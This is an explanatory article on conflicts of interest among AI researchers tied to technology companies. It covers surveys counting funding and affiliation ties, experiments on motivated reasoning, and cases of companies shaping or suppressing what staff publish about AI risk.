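# Conflicts of interest among AI researchers funded by technology companies, and the credibility of their safety reassurances

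## What counts as a conflict of interest, and how many AI researchers have one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is done in universities, government laboratories and, increasingly, the companies that sell the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large technology companies employ many of the field's researchers, pay for part of the work of professors and students, and decide which outsiders may examine their systems. So when a government or newspaper asks how dangerous AI is, the person who answers often has a financial tie to the industry, and some of these people answer that the danger is small or under control. Doctors and public-health researchers have argued for decades over how much weight such an answer deserves when a company pays the speaker. The argument is newer in AI, and much of the evidence so far comes from attempts to count the ties.

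### The meaning of the term

A person has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest, such as pay or shares in a company, could bias their professional judgement. A judge who owns stock in a firm that appears before her has a conflict even if she would have ruled the same way without it. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) uses a fuller definition from a 2001 book on the professions by Michael Davis and Andrew Stark. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.) Under that definition, a person has a conflict if they exercise judgement on somebody else's behalf and have an interest, which may be money but also loyalty or emotion, that tends to make this judgement less reliable than it would normally be.

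Whether someone has a conflict of interest depends partly on whom they are acting for. A Google engineer who improves a Google model has no conflict, since she is doing what her employer pays her to do. If she then assures a parliamentary committee that the model is safe, the committee relies on her judgement, and her salary becomes a secondary interest. She has a conflict even if she is honest. Bosten and Kleinberg stress that a person can have a conflict of interest without acting on it.

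Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, found no universal wording for the definition of a conflict of interest. They settled on what the definitions have in common, which is that personal interests interfere with the duties of a role. Read strictly, that requires the interference to happen, and outsiders can't check whether it did. They can check whether an expert receives a salary or grant from a company, so defining the conflict by the expert's situation lets researchers count conflicts. That count doesn't directly measure how many experts hold a biased view.

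### General and specific reassurances

A safety reassurance is a claim that a risk from AI is small or under control. Some reassurances are general. In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the fear of AI soon growing powerful enough to threaten people was "complete B.S." Others are specific to one model or product. In August 2024 OpenAI published the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, for its model GPT-4o. OpenAI rated the model's overall risk "medium", the highest rating at which its rules then allowed release.

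The difference affects which ties matter to a listener. LeCun's claim covers the whole technology, so a stake in any AI company is relevant to it, and any well-read critic can dispute it from public evidence. OpenAI's rating rests on tests that OpenAI ran or arranged on its own system. Almost everyone in a position to give such a specific reassurance works for the developer or needs its permission, so the conflict is clear without a survey. General reassurances also come from professors, whose ties are looser and much harder to see. Researchers who have tried to count conflicts of interest have focused on professors.

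A tie to a competitor can also matter, because it may bias research against a company. When the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, published work critical of Google's funding of academics, Google questioned it because the group's funders included Oracle, a rival. Abdalla and Abdalla recount the episode in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) and remark that Google was adopting the view they themselves hold of how company money affects research.

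### The ties, from payroll to job hopes

The strength of a tie depends roughly on how much of a person's income depends on the company's fortunes and whether that dependence continues today.

Salary and equity create the strongest conflicts of interest. The firm pays its employees, and its shareholders' wealth rises and falls with its valuation, so a public alarm that led to strict regulation could cost them a great deal. Joint posts, in which a researcher works for both a university and a company, come close behind. Abdalla and Abdalla give the example of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto whose faculty has included a Google vice-president and the heads of the AI branches of Uber and Nvidia. Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025) report in *Irresponsible AI* that such joint appointments have increased in AI. They remain unusual in science at large. Bosten and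 Kleinberg cite an analysis of 22 million articles which found that, in every discipline, fewer than one in twenty authors with several affiliations combined a university with a company.

Research grants and student fellowships usually pay for a laboratory, a doctoral student or equipment, and seldom enrich the professor personally. But a laboratory that depends on renewable grants has a reason to stay on good terms with the funder. Past employment is a weaker conflict still, because the salary has stopped, though the researcher may still have friends at the company or own shares in it. It can include a summer internship, a consultancy or a term as a visiting researcher. Mohamed Abdalla, a co-author of the Grey Hoodie paper, declares in it that he once interned at Google and that part of his funding comes from the Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry.

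Some ties involve no cash. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, note that funding can take the form of access to models, datasets, computing power and expertise. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe the same problem in technology research generally, where the companies that pay for much of the field also control the data it needs. A researcher who wants to study a company's system critically must usually ask the company first. Access ranks low when ties are measured in money, but it may matter most for a specific reassurance, because an outside tester who annoys the developer can lose access to the system as well as funding.

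Conference sponsorship affects nearly everyone in the field, but each person only slightly. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, an article from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, covers who paid for the top 25 between 2019 and 2021. Of the ten sponsors that supported the most conferences, six were Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company DeepMind. The US National Science Foundation was the only non-corporate donor among the most frequent and generous, and it usually gave between $15,000 and $25,000 at a time. A company that gave $50,000 or more to a 2021 conference on human–computer interaction was entitled to 34 benefits.

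Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who has helped to run such conferences, objected in the comments under the article that it gave no evidence that sponsors control what anyone studies. In his experience, registration fees cover the core costs and company money pays for extras such as student travel grants, which the organisers could drop. His objection is a good answer to the word "controls" in the title, and it shows why sponsorship belongs near the bottom of the order. It is a weaker answer to concerns about who sits on the committees. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that seven of the twelve board members of NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had corporate affiliations, as did its treasurer and its secretary.

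The hope of a job ranks lowest, because no money has changed hands, but it may be the most common tie among young researchers. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson tracked the hiring of AI researchers in a 2023 paper in *Science*. In their data, as cited by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 21% of new PhDs in AI-related fields at US and Canadian universities went to industry in 2004, and 70% in 2020. The number of professors who left for companies grew eightfold after 2006. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, an analysis of publication records, found that young and highly cited scholars at leading institutions are the most likely to leave. So a doctoral student in AI who speaks about the risks of a company's products is, more often than not, speaking about a possible employer or one of its competitors. The counts below don't include this tie.

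### Four computer science departments in 2020

Many later writers start from a count by Abdalla and Abdalla, a computer scientist at Toronto and a researcher at Harvard Medical School. They listed the 267 non-retired, tenure-track research professors in computer science at four leading research universities: MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto.

They then checked each professor's website and published CV to see whether the professor had ever won a grant or award from a Big Tech company, received funding from one for any part of their doctoral or postdoctoral training, or worked for one as an employee, consultant, intern or visitor. They defined "Big Tech" as fourteen firms, chosen by discussion and a vote that included people outside the project: Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI. They recorded "unknown" where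 a website held too little information.

They identified the professors who work on AI, and also those who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

| Professors | Tie counted | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes, as share of known cases | Yes, as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (267) | Grant or award | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
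| All (267) | Any financial tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |
| AI (135) | Grant or award | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| AI (135) | Any financial tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% |
| AI ethics (49) | Grant or award | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |
| AI ethics (49) | Any financial tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% |

The two right-hand columns differ so much because Abdalla and Abdalla could not classify 119 of the 267 professors. The 84% is 125 of the 148 they could classify. If none of the unclassified professors had a tie, the true share among all 267 would be 47%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. For grants and awards alone, the same calculation gives a range of 29% to 73%. Where the true share falls in these ranges depends on whether professors who post a full CV resemble those who do not. Some may post one partly to show off prizes, including company awards, which would push the known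 share up. But Abdalla and Abdalla also treated every published CV as complete, so they counted a professor who left a grant off the list as a "no", which would push the share down.

One comparison in the table gets little attention. Ethics researchers look more entangled than computer scientists in general, and Abdalla and Abdalla say as much. Set beside other AI professors, though, they have the same rate of direct grants, 58% of known cases. The gap for any financial tie is 97% against 88%, on a base of 33 people. The count shows that company money is widespread among the professors who study AI's harms. It gives little support to the idea that companies paid them more often than their colleagues in AI. (The published breakdown by university for any tie among AI professors also contains what looks like a copying slip, since the Stanford and Berkeley rows repeat the ethics figures. The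 totals do fit the number of professors.)

The 84% figure is easily misquoted. The Princeton CITP article says that "84% of CS professors receive at least some industry funding", but the figure covers only professors at four elite departments whose funding status is known. It also counts ties from any point in a career, including old internships, rather than just current funding. Abdalla and Abdalla also overstate their results. They write that a majority of AI ethics faculty look to Big Tech for money, and that they have shown that the majority of faculty at the four universities have had direct funding. Their own table supports only 39% and 29% of the full groups, respectively.

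A smaller count in the same paper has also been misdescribed. Abdalla and Abdalla searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary on machine learning and topics such as fairness or bias, and found 17 pieces about AI's effects on society. Ten of the 17, or 59%, had at least one author with a past or present tie to one of the listed companies. Four years later, Gnewuch and Ruas cited this as 59% of papers on the subject in top AI journals, but *Nature* and *Science* are general science journals, and the sample was 17 articles.

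Abdalla and Abdalla caution that the pattern may not hold outside elite universities, where money and computing power concentrate. They do not claim that companies set out to influence anyone, and say they could not prove such an intention. They also think that most academics mean well. The survey ended before ChatGPT appeared and before Anthropic existed, and it counts a grant from Samsung or Intel for work on chips the same as it would a grant from OpenAI.

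### Counts of papers

Later studies mostly count papers, because software can process tens of thousands of them, whereas researchers have to look up each CV by hand. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists a 2023 study by Abdalla and colleagues that used both, covering 78,187 language-technology papers and 701 author CVs.

Gnewuch and Ruas examined the funding of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, using the funders' names that the publication database Scopus extracts from acknowledgements. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, so the figures cover companies of every size, despite the "Big Tech" in their title. The share of papers acknowledging company funding was 0.6% in 1998 and 4% in 2016, reached 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, public bodies and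 non-profits funded 51% of the papers and companies funded 10%, while 39% named no funder. The sample leaves out NeurIPS, which the database did not cover, and Gnewuch and Ruas treat their figures as a lower bound because authors forget or omit acknowledgements.

Hagendorff and Meding had already searched acknowledgements in papers from three conferences, including NeurIPS, for 2015 to 2019, looking only at papers whose authors all gave academic affiliations. Roughly 15% to 20% of these papers named a company in the acknowledgements, with no clear trend over the five years. Their criterion was broader than Gnewuch and Ruas's because it counted any mention of a company, which could include thanking Google for a hardware gift or a colleague's help.

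Bosten and Kleinberg downloaded the papers published at the main language-technology venues since 2000, kept 58,687 of them, and labelled each author's affiliation as academic or industrial. At least one author worked for a company in 27.65% of the papers. The yearly share stayed under a quarter from 2002 to 2018, rose to a peak of 36% in 2022, and was still above a third in 2024. It was 18% at workshops and 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's two leading conferences. Only 2.68% of the papers came from company authors alone, so the typical paper with a company author is a collaboration between company employees and academics.

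A 2022 study by Birhane and colleagues is cited for two quite different figures. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite it for the share of papers with a Big Tech author at NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine-learning conference, which rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19. Princeton CITP cites it for "nearly 80%" in 2018–19, a figure that includes papers with any corporate tie, through funding or affiliation. The Princeton article also mentions that the sample consisted of the most-cited papers. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues omit this, which matters because highly cited papers have more company authors than ordinary ones.

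In the newest large count, the share of empirical AI papers with an industry author has declined notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021, though it was higher at the end of the decade studied than at the start. That count, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the number and share of papers written jointly by universities and companies have grown since 2017 and 2018, with 612 such papers from Microsoft Research Asia, 544 from Alibaba and 57 from Google. Both results can be true, because the second study measures only joint papers and appears to draw on a different mix of conferences.

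Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that the companies' researchers have moved their claims outside conferences. If so, a falling share at conferences would not be good news for independence. Meta released its report on the LLaMA model only as a preprint, and OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website. Documents like these contain most of the specific reassurances about new models, and none of the conference counts includes them.

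### Why the shares differ so much

About a tenth of papers acknowledge company money, between a quarter and a third of language-technology papers have a company author, and 84% of the classifiable professors at four universities had some tie to a company. These figures can all be true because they measure different things. If a professor held a Microsoft fellowship as a student, won a Google award in 2017, and published a paper in 2022 with a public grant and two academic co-authors, Abdalla and Abdalla would record a tie, Bosten and Kleinberg would label the paper academic, and Gnewuch and Ruas would file it under public funding.

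Part of the gap between the share of papers with company funding and the share of researchers who have received it arises because researchers write many papers. Suppose companies fund one paper in ten, and a professor has written twenty. If every paper had the same independent chance, the probability that at least one of the twenty had company funding would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The true figure would be lower because the same laboratories win company grants repeatedly, but a small share of papers can still involve a large share of researchers. Larger teams similarly raise the share of papers with a company author. If 6% of researchers worked for companies and authors teamed up at random, 6% of single-author papers would have a company author, but 27% of five-author papers would. Some of the rise in industry-affiliated papers could therefore come from longer author lists, even if the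 same share of researchers worked for companies.

The methods also detect different ties. A count of acknowledgements can miss the strongest tie, a salary, because a Google employee has no reason to thank Google for funding. A count of affiliations catches salaries but misses grants. A CV shows ties from ten years ago, which neither count records, but it will not show free computing credits or a pending job application. Gnewuch and Ruas defend their low figure on the ground that direct funding shapes research more precisely than an affiliation does. That may be true of the choice of topic in a given paper. But a professor's public statement about whether AI is dangerous belongs to no particular project, so the career count seems the better guide there, provided that it separates a current consultancy from a summer job in 2004. Abdalla and Abdalla did not publish that split.

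### Ties that nobody declares

All of these numbers depend on what researchers choose to disclose in their papers. Hagendorff and Meding found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only three of the 10,772 papers they could search. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences in language technology, does not require such a statement in its code of ethics, although researchers who publish there must declare their interests when they publish in academic journals. The omission does little harm when the author is a company employee, because the employer's name appears under the title, but it hides much more when the author is a professor with a consultancy or a company-funded laboratory, who may list only the university.

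Neither pair of researchers tried to estimate how many ties went undisclosed, which requires comparing each paper with outside records of its authors' jobs and grants. Cailin O'Connor, Joseph Bak-Coleman and two colleagues have made that kind of estimate for social media research, a neighbouring field whose researchers also depend on a few companies for data and money. UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) reports their result, which comes from a preprint and may still change.

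## How can company money change what a researcher says about risk?

A company can change what the public hears about the dangers of AI without corrupting anyone. It can fund researchers who already think the risks are small, pay for studies of some dangers and ignore others, choose which outsiders may examine its models, and edit or forbid what its own staff publish. In all of these cases, the researchers may keep the views they already had. Company money changes their judgement only through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence, often without realising it, so that it supports the conclusion one would like.

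### Selection by funders

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how funders shaped a whole field of heart medicine without changing any researcher's mind. In the late 1970s, cardiologists hoped that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would also prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make the irregularity worse. His colleagues tested them by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and checked only whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

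Drug companies chose to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should judge such drugs, where one speaker called counting deaths "unreasonably expensive". The quick method gradually became the default, even among researchers without company money. In 1989 a randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' odds of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

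Morganroth had recommended the quick method before the companies paid him, so he could truthfully say that their money had not changed his views. Winkle's views did change, and when he identified a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

Company money can make funded researchers more reassuring as a group without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a company funds 100 honest researchers, half of whom use methods that tend to give reassuring results. At the end of each round, it renews the grants of 80% of that half and 40% of the others. After one round, 40 of the first group and 20 of the second still have grants. After two rounds the numbers are 32 and 8, and after three they are about 26 and 3. The share of funded researchers whose methods tend to give reassuring results has then risen from 50% to about 89%.

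Each round multiplies the odds that a funded researcher leans towards reassurance by the ratio of the two renewal rates, which is two in this example. A milder preference has a slower effect. If the company renewed 80% of the reassuring researchers and 70% of the worried ones, the reassuring share would reach 60% after three rounds and 79% after ten. The same calculation applies in reverse to a funder that prefers worried researchers.

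A survey of all 100 people, including the 71 who lost their grants, would still find an even split. The public gets a distorted picture only if the funded researchers are heard more, and Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation to see how that could happen. Twenty simulated researchers choose between two treatments, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%. Each researcher tests whichever treatment looks better to them, then uses the rules of probability to update their belief based on their own results and their neighbours'. Because their methods differ, some of them see a higher success rate for the worse treatment than it really has. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the newcomer who replaces them copies the method of an existing researcher, most often a productive one.

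Holman and Bruner then added a company that pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method is biased towards the worse treatment by more than a set margin. The more the company spent, the less often the simulated community settled on the better treatment. The company had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because it had no researcher to favour over the others.

They also tried adding a public funder that supports the most productive researchers. That made matters worse, because company money had already made the researchers the company favoured look productive. Public money helped considerably once the funder ignored company-paid trials when ranking applicants.

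A simulation shows that selection can mislead a field of honest researchers, but it can't show how often this happens. AI risk research meets the model's main condition, since researchers disagree widely about method. Some test what today's systems do, and others reason about what future ones might do. To find out whether AI companies select researchers this way, someone would have to compare the earlier publications of grant recipients and rejected applicants. If the two groups had held similar views about risk, and companies renewed critics' grants as often as other researchers' grants, the companies would not be selecting.

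The companies hold those records. Lawsuits eventually forced tobacco companies to make similar records public. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that lawyers, rather than scientists, usually decided what the cigarette makers' grant-giving body, the Council for Tobacco Research, would fund, and that the lawyers refused any proposal that acknowledged smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. Nothing comparable has come out about AI companies.

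### Which questions get studied

A company that pays for research usually has a say in what gets studied. Suppose an AI company funds studies of offensive chatbot replies, which it can measure and fix, but none on whether people become dependent on the chatbot. Ten years later, an expert can truthfully say that offensive replies have become rarer and that there is little evidence of dependence. Listeners will take this as reassurance on both counts, although there is little evidence of dependence because few people looked for it.

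By 1986 the tobacco council boasted of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla report that most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and that some went to other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Much of this was good science, but it was still useful to the industry. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, industry lawyers showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools the industry had supported.

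Technology companies can steer the AI research agenda with computing power and data as well as money. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues argue that the concentration of these resources has made it hard to do critical research without the industry's involvement. They quote Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who runs the messaging service Signal, on the companies' control of tools and software: "they make the water in which AI research swims". Birhane and colleagues support their wider argument with 249 examples of company influence on regulation and public debate, taken from 100 news articles. These examples can show that a tactic exists, but they say they did not try to measure how far companies have succeeded.

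Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research*, argues that companies steer research by rewarding agreement, with little need to punish dissent. She notes that US federal spending on research and development fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022, and that business now pays for over 70% of the national total. Her evidence about the AI research agenda is weaker. She points out that companies building large language models, the technology behind chatbots, received nearly $34 billion in 2024, far more than those applying AI to health or education, but investment in businesses is weak evidence of which questions university researchers ask.

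Abdalla and Abdalla offer more direct evidence. They looked up the organisers of every workshop on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019. All but one had at least one organiser with a current or recent tie to Big Tech. The exception was about AI in financial services, and its speakers or organisers included the heads of AI at four big banks. Organisers can shape the agenda because they choose speakers and topics, but the count doesn't show how they used that influence.

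Defenders of company funding can reply that it pays for research nobody else would fund. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, said in 2020 that the company's researchers had published more than 200 papers on developing AI responsibly in a year, out of more than 1,000 projects. Those figures are a fair answer to the claim that companies ignore the subject, but they don't show whether companies avoid the questions that could embarrass them. To test that, one could ask researchers without company ties to list the most important open questions about risk, then check whether companies fund the embarrassing ones as often as the others. Comparing company grants with public ones would be a poorer test. Varma says that public agencies increasingly align their grants with private priorities. If so, the two could look alike because companies had influenced both.

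### Motivated reasoning

Scientists who work in industry often find the suspicion of bias insulting. Holman and Bruner quote three who, in a toxicology journal in 2016, called it "completely irrational" because researchers in companies, universities and government come from the same laboratories and have the same training. Experiments can test this argument by randomly giving similar people different stakes and showing them the same evidence.

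Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran an experiment based on a court case in the 1990s. David Autor, an economist at MIT, describes it in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Each guessed how much a real judge had awarded after reading the same file, with a small bonus for a close guess. They then tried to agree on a settlement, and both lost money if they failed.

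The people playing the motorcyclist predicted awards almost twice as large, on average, as those playing the driver. In one version of the experiment, half the pairs learned their roles only after reading the file and making their predictions. If people interpret evidence in their own favor as they read it, these pairs should have been less biased. They were, and they settled far more often. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in their review of this work, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information.

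In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested a way to reduce bias in negotiators. They gave 49 pairs of business students the same legal case and asked both members of 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own side's position before negotiating.

| | Ordinary pairs (26) | Pairs who listed their own weaknesses (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
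| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

The remaining gap of $4,676 is too small to tell apart from zero in a group of this size. In earlier work, Babcock and Loewenstein had told people about the bias, but this had no effect. People expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman ran a similar test on 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. They gave the auditors five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The auditors also gave their own view of the correct accounting,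 which differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

An eight-point difference is modest, but the experiment made it hard to find one. The stake existed only as a sentence on a questionnaire, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The auditors had also recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction over its work for a client, so they had reason to be careful.

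In a second experiment, 112 members of the public, in groups of four, played a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They all received the same information about a company that was for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers estimated the company's value. Their clients would never see these estimates, and advisers earned a bonus for coming close to the valuation by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the panel's.

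The experimenters also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some hoped that the client would reward them afterwards. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates, and even advisers on a flat fee leaned towards their client. With only 56 advisers in six groups, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of pay. But it does suggest that an unconditional grant isn't enough to protect a researcher's judgement, since being on somebody's side can bias it without any financial incentive. This fits the idea of moral seduction, which Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* to explain why professionals often don't notice how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

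The experiments are good evidence that training and honesty do not make people immune to motivated reasoning. They are weaker evidence about the size of the effect in AI. The advisers openly acted for one side for about an hour, which is more like being a company spokesperson than a professor with a company grant. But the effect could also be larger in AI, because a company employee's stake can last for years and be worth a great deal of money, and the evidence about future AI systems is at least as ambiguous as an accounting puzzle. A direct test would be to give researchers with and without company ties the same safety results, with the developer's name removed from some copies. It would count against motivated reasoning if both groups judged the results alike and the name made no difference to either.

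### Dependence on access

Outside testers who expect to need a developer's permission again have a reason to soften a finding, delay it or choose a less awkward question. The developer can also stop inviting testers who embarrass it, just as a funder can stop supporting researchers whose findings it dislikes.

The best-documented cases of such retaliation come from other industries. Winkle lost his contracts. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Imperial Tobacco stopped sponsoring an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after students there helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Facebook said that the extension collected data without users' permission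 and that disabling the accounts was in line with a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. A commission official replied that the order did not require Facebook to block research in the public interest.

There is less evidence about AI models themselves. Birhane and colleagues repeat a list by Bak-Coleman and colleagues of ways companies can skew findings, including inhibiting independent research and collaborating selectively. The list shows that companies have the means to skew findings, but gives little indication of how often they do so.

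Developers also have a reason not to punish critics, because an endorsement from a tester who has never criticised anyone is worth little to them. Testers who depend on developers for access can still take part in public debate. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test the models of leading developers, testified at a US Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. Their appearance doesn't show whether they held anything back.

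Researchers can detect whether dependence on companies for access to models influences what testers report by following testers over time. If those who published damaging results received the next model as early, and on the same terms, as those who published favourable ones, this dependence would have little effect. Contracts that guarantee access for several years, whatever the tester finds, would reduce the effect further.

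### Control over what staff publish and say

Company control over staff is the easiest of these mechanisms to document, because it leaves emails and contracts. The fullest account of a company's review of research papers is a Reuters investigation, republished by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Besides the usual checks for trade secrets, Google began requiring researchers that year to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up certain subjects, including face analysis, religion, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Reuters found that Google had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers.

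A senior manager at Google told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, the software that chooses what people see on services such as YouTube. The manager added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version says that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The researchers also removed all references to Google's products.

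Another paper showed that AI language systems can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from the material used to build them. The authors and company reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails before Google published the paper. The finding stayed in, but the authors had removed a passage on how such leaks might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. A technical reader would lose little, but a legislator would lose the explanation of why the finding matters, and peer reviewers would have no reason to notice the omission.

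Google declined to comment on the story. Its best-known dispute over research began the same month, when Timnit Gebru, who led its AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, left the company. Gebru said Google had fired her for questioning an order not to publish a paper on the harms of language models, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Dean argued that the paper dwelled on harms without discussing the work under way to reduce them. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review. Dean promised to improve the review process, and in February 2021 Reuters reported that Google planned to change its procedures by July.

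In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused, though by his account the equity made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained similar provisions and carried his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

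The agreements suppressed warnings, though they would not have made anyone say that OpenAI's models were safe. Anyone who judged the company by how many former employees criticised it would therefore have counted too few critics.

A month later thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public with confidential information after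 other channels have failed.

The last request is the most contentious because companies have legitimate secrets, some of which concern dangerous capabilities. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was important and already had an anonymous hotline. That July, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company's severance agreements had routinely included non-disparagement terms. He said Anthropic had never tied them to equity, was removing them, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

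A dispute arose at OpenAI in 2025 over research on jobs. In December, *Wired* reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left the company's economic research team. In a parting message, he told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm. Unnamed sources told *Wired* that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should publish on hard subjects but also build solutions, because it was releasing the technology. OpenAI said that it had widened the scope of the team's work. The published facts are consistent with either suppression or an ordinary disagreement about the role of a company's economists.

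Pressure on researchers can also be informal. In September 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies the dangers of AI, released interviews in which current and former employees of AI companies gave their personal views on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). Most of the speakers were former employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says this is because current staff are under pressure not to discuss the subject. He says that the pressure is mainly cultural, that some staff also lack permission, and that this is especially so at Anthropic. He offers no documents to support the claim, and another possible explanation is that the most worried people are the most likely to resign. If a company gave all its staff written permission to speak about risk in a personal capacity and many of them then did, that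 would support Mowshowitz's explanation.

Outsiders can check research papers for company influence by comparing drafts with the published versions, as Reuters did. If a company kept a public register of the risk studies it began, outsiders could also count how many were never published.

### Which mechanisms disclosure can reach

Disclosure, meaning telling readers about a financial or other tie, helps most against motivated reasoning. If a researcher declares a consultancy, readers know to look harder at the judgement calls. They still don't know how large the bias is, and the researcher can't tell them. The buyers' advisers underestimated their own bias by a factor of about thirty. Declaring the tie doesn't remove the bias either. Asking researchers to set out the strongest evidence against their own conclusion, as the students did with their court case, looks more promising.

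The usual conflict-of-interest declarations don't cover whether a company controls what researchers can say or whether they depend on it for access. An author can name an employer without saying whether its lawyers edited the paper, and a tester who declares no payment may still depend on the developer for access to its next model. A journal or parliamentary committee could ask about both, but it would get no useful answer from people bound by an agreement like OpenAI's old one, which forbade them to mention the agreement itself.

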